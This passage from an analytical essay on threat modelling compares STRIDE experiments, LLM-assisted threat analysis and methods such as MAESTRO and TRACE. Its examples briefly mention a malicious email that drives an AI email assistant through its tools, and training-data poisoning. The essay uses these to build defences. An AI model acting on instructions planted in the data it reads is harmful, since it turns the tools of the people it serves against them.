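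The company can deal with this by requiring a new diagram before anybody connects a tool, or by drawing every tool that the agent may ever use and analysing the worst case. Neither works for an agent that can find and install its own tools, because nobody knows in advance what to draw. Trust levels can also change under a defence that extends trust as a task proceeds, as ATrust does, so the agent may trust different data at the end of the task than at the start.

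Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for a system like the bank's, which changes only when engineers change it. It holds for the assistant as long as somebody controls which tools the assistant has. A diagram of an agent that extends itself shows the agent only as it was when the diagram was drawn, so the company would do better to restrict what the agent can install than to keep redrawing the diagram.

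### Experiments with students

Premise 4 is about how well people perform, so testing it requires evidence from people doing threat modelling. Some studies compare STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction, which is closer to working from flows that cross a boundary. If attention to flows made a large difference, the per-interaction teams should do better.

In the original experiment, 110 students worked in teams for about four hours. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, who had about two hours. Each team drew a diagram of a remote home-monitoring system and then listed the threats it found. The researchers compared these lists with their own reference list. **Precision** is the share of a team's reported threats that were correct.

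| Experiment | Version of STRIDE | Correct threats per team | Correct threats per hour | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Per element | 14.3 | 4.35 | 0.62 |
| Original | Per interaction | 11.6 | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| Replication | Per element | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Replication | Per interaction | 5.9 | 3.57 | 0.43 |

The per-element teams did slightly better in the original study and slightly worse in the replication, but none of the differences in precision or correct threats per hour was statistically significant.

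Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equivalent, which for precision meant a difference of no more than five percentage points. They couldn't show this either, and concluded that the versions are not equivalent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to show that the versions are equivalent doesn't show that they differ. The replication had only 22 teams, and their results varied widely, with one team reporting 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. A rough 95% interval for the difference in precision, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 21 points in favour of the per-element version to 27 points in favour of the per-interaction version. The experiment is therefore compatible with working by interaction greatly improving precision, greatly reducing it, or having no effect.

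The original study did find a significant difference in **recall**, the share of the real threats that a team finds, but the replication didn't measure it. Recall is probably the more important measure for premise 4, since a false threat wastes some of a team's time but a missed one may go undefended.

Neither experiment tests the premise directly, because neither had a group that worked without trust boundaries or a group that worked from an attack catalogue. The students in both groups worked from diagrams, and STRIDE's diagrams include trust boundaries.

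A later study comes closer. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned an experiment with professionals on whether diagrams help people judge threats. The experiment had no results yet, but they had run a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student read about updating code on GitHub and starting a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For each task, the student judged five realistic and five bogus threats. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive a data-flow diagram, help from ChatGPT, both or neither.

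| What the student had besides the description | Realistic threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with a diagram accepted fewer realistic threats and more bogus ones than students without a diagram, whether or not they had ChatGPT. The difference for realistic threats was just significant by the usual convention (p = 0.048). Mbaka and Tuma still conclude that diagrams had no strong effect in either direction. Their caution is sensible, since each group had about ten students and the study made several comparisons, but the pilot doesn't support premise 4.

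One of the bogus threats, in which an attacker without an account submits code to somebody else's repository, suggests why a diagram might not help with this task. The researchers count the threat as bogus because GitHub lets owners set rules that protect their code. The standard notation has no symbol for such a rule, an example of the gap in security measures that Sion and colleagues describe, so a student couldn't tell from the arrow into the repository that a rule blocks the attack.

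Judging threats from a list resembles the step where a team decides which catalogue entries to keep. Finding threats is a different task, and a diagram could easily help more with that. The pilot also didn't test outsider influence, so it can't show whether students would have judged threats better if they had followed that influence from one flow to the next.

Students who used ChatGPT accepted more of the realistic threats but also more of the bogus ones, and all of them took its first answer. Most had little background in security. A student who accepts nearly everything will catch most real threats but barely shorten the company's long list.

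### Language models as analysts

A language model might do the work if people find it tedious. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight small models on STRIDE classification. Some were general, and others had extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity. Each model received short descriptions of six threats to 5G phone networks and had to name the STRIDE categories that applied to each threat.

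The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall, and deducted marks for unusable output such as invented categories. When each model gave its single most likely answer, the best score was 68.75%, achieved by a general model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with worked examples in its prompt. Extra training in security or telecommunications didn't consistently help.

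The score is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 56%, and only three of the 26 combinations of model and prompt scored higher. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer was "yes" for 14 of them, so always answering "yes" would find all 14 and add 22 false positives.

These results apply to models far smaller than the leading ones, and six threats are too few to rank even those reliably. The test also measured only whether a model could label a threat that somebody else had already found, so the results don't show whether it could identify for itself that merchants' payments reach the bank's training data.

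Grofsky (2025) evaluated AegisShield, a tool that does generate threats, using generative AI together with STRIDE and ATT&CK. He compared more than 8,000 of its threats with 243 threats from 15 published case studies and found a statistically significant similarity in meaning between the two sets. This is encouraging, but a generated threat can resemble an expert's and still not apply to the system. For example, "an attacker poisons the training data" would resemble many experts' threats but would be wrong for the email assistant.

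### Assets, attackers, layers or authority first

Even if trust boundaries are useful, a team might do better to start with assets. Microsoft advises this rather than starting with attacks, and it counts users' safety, their trust in the system and the integrity of an agent's actions as assets. It says teams often neglect such abstract assets.

Starting from assets works better for harm that has no attacker. If the bank starts with the correctness of its decisions, it will ask what could make them wrong. The answers include dishonest merchants and false fraud reports, but also customers who change their shopping habits. Analysts can also use assets to write rules about what a system must never do. For example, the company might decide that the assistant must never send mail to an address that didn't come from the employee or the company's records. The company can write that rule without predicting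 any particular attack, and the rule would block several attacks.

Microsoft also ranks threats differently, using impact to set a threat's priority and likelihood to determine only the kind of response. It objects to multiplying the two because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day in a global product. That problem comes from ignoring the number of interactions, not from multiplying them by mistake. If a company's staff make 2,000 requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure will occur about once every 500 days, and the company can reasonably treat it differently from a firm that handles billions of requests.

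But an asset list doesn't show who can reach the assets. The bank can value its decisions highly and still not realise that a merchant's payments help train the next model. Microsoft seems to recognise this, since it still tells teams to begin by mapping where untrusted data enters.

Other methods give more attention to the attacker. Beyer puts PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, in this group, but according to his summary it begins with business objectives. The team then defines the technical scope and breaks the application into its components, so it knows the system fairly well before it analyses threats. It simulates attacks in the sixth of the seven stages.

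Thinking about a particular attacker can reveal attacks that a flow-by-flow analysis describes only vaguely. A team that imagines the dishonest merchant will soon ask what he would do after the bank declined a payment, and an obvious answer is that he would split it and try again. Going through the flows in order might produce only "tampering at A1". But the team would probably not think of every attacker, and might well overlook an intruder in the data vendor's systems, whom it would consider when it examined A5.

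MAESTRO, a framework for agents, divides a system into layers such as the model, its data and the infrastructure, which is convenient when different specialists look after different layers. The supplier's malicious email is awkward to analyse this way, because it arrives as data, takes effect in the model and does its damage through a tool. Three specialists could each review their own layer and find nothing wrong. Beyer's method also has layers (protocols, systems and organisations), and he warns that failures routinely cross between them.

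TRACE stands for the five things that Beyer wants a team to record: threat actors, roles, assets, critical invariants and edges. An **invariant** is a property that must stay true, such as "nobody can both change the fraud model and approve its release". That invariant would have caught the bank's engineer. Edges are the places where value, data or control passes between parties, including trust boundaries. TRACE still uses STRIDE to find threats. It then examines the worst ones with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps. Senior reviewers must approve the work at several points.

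Beyer compares TRACE with nine established methods, and only TRACE gets full marks on every feature he rates. This was almost inevitable, because he chose the features to expose weaknesses in the kind of organisation that TRACE was built for. He works for the security company that developed the method, and he acknowledges that the evidence for it comes from professional practice, not a controlled study. He also concedes that it takes more work than a quick STRIDE analysis. His argument about insiders is convincing without the ratings. A small team could use the invariants without adopting the rest of the method.

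Microsoft and Beyer therefore both look for trust boundaries and disagree mainly about what analysts should do first. For the two example systems, a sensible compromise would be to spend the first ten minutes on assets and what the system must never do, then draw the flows. This is a judgement about convenience, since none of these sources measured whether one starting point finds more attacks than another.

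### A fairer test of premise 4

None of the experiments with students or language models used a machine learning system as its subject. A direct test could use the bank and the email assistant. One group of teams would receive descriptions of both systems and the ATLAS catalogue. A second would receive the same material plus instructions for marking boundaries and following outsider influence. A third would start with assets. All the teams would have the same amount of time, including any time spent drawing, so that no method could find more threats just by taking longer.

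The test would need to be larger than the replication. If teams varied as much in precision as they did there, researchers would need about 30 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. With pairs of analysts, that makes about 180 people. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly four times as many. Recall might vary more or less than precision, so a pilot should measure that first.

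The hardest part would be deciding which threats are right. Mbaka and Tuma built their reference lists from STRIDE analyses, which was reasonable for comparing two versions of STRIDE. In this test, a list derived from a diagram would favour the teams that drew one. The researchers could instead build working copies of both systems and pay testers to attack them in any way they liked. An attack would count as relevant if it succeeded, and the researchers could check how many of these attacks each group of teams had predicted.
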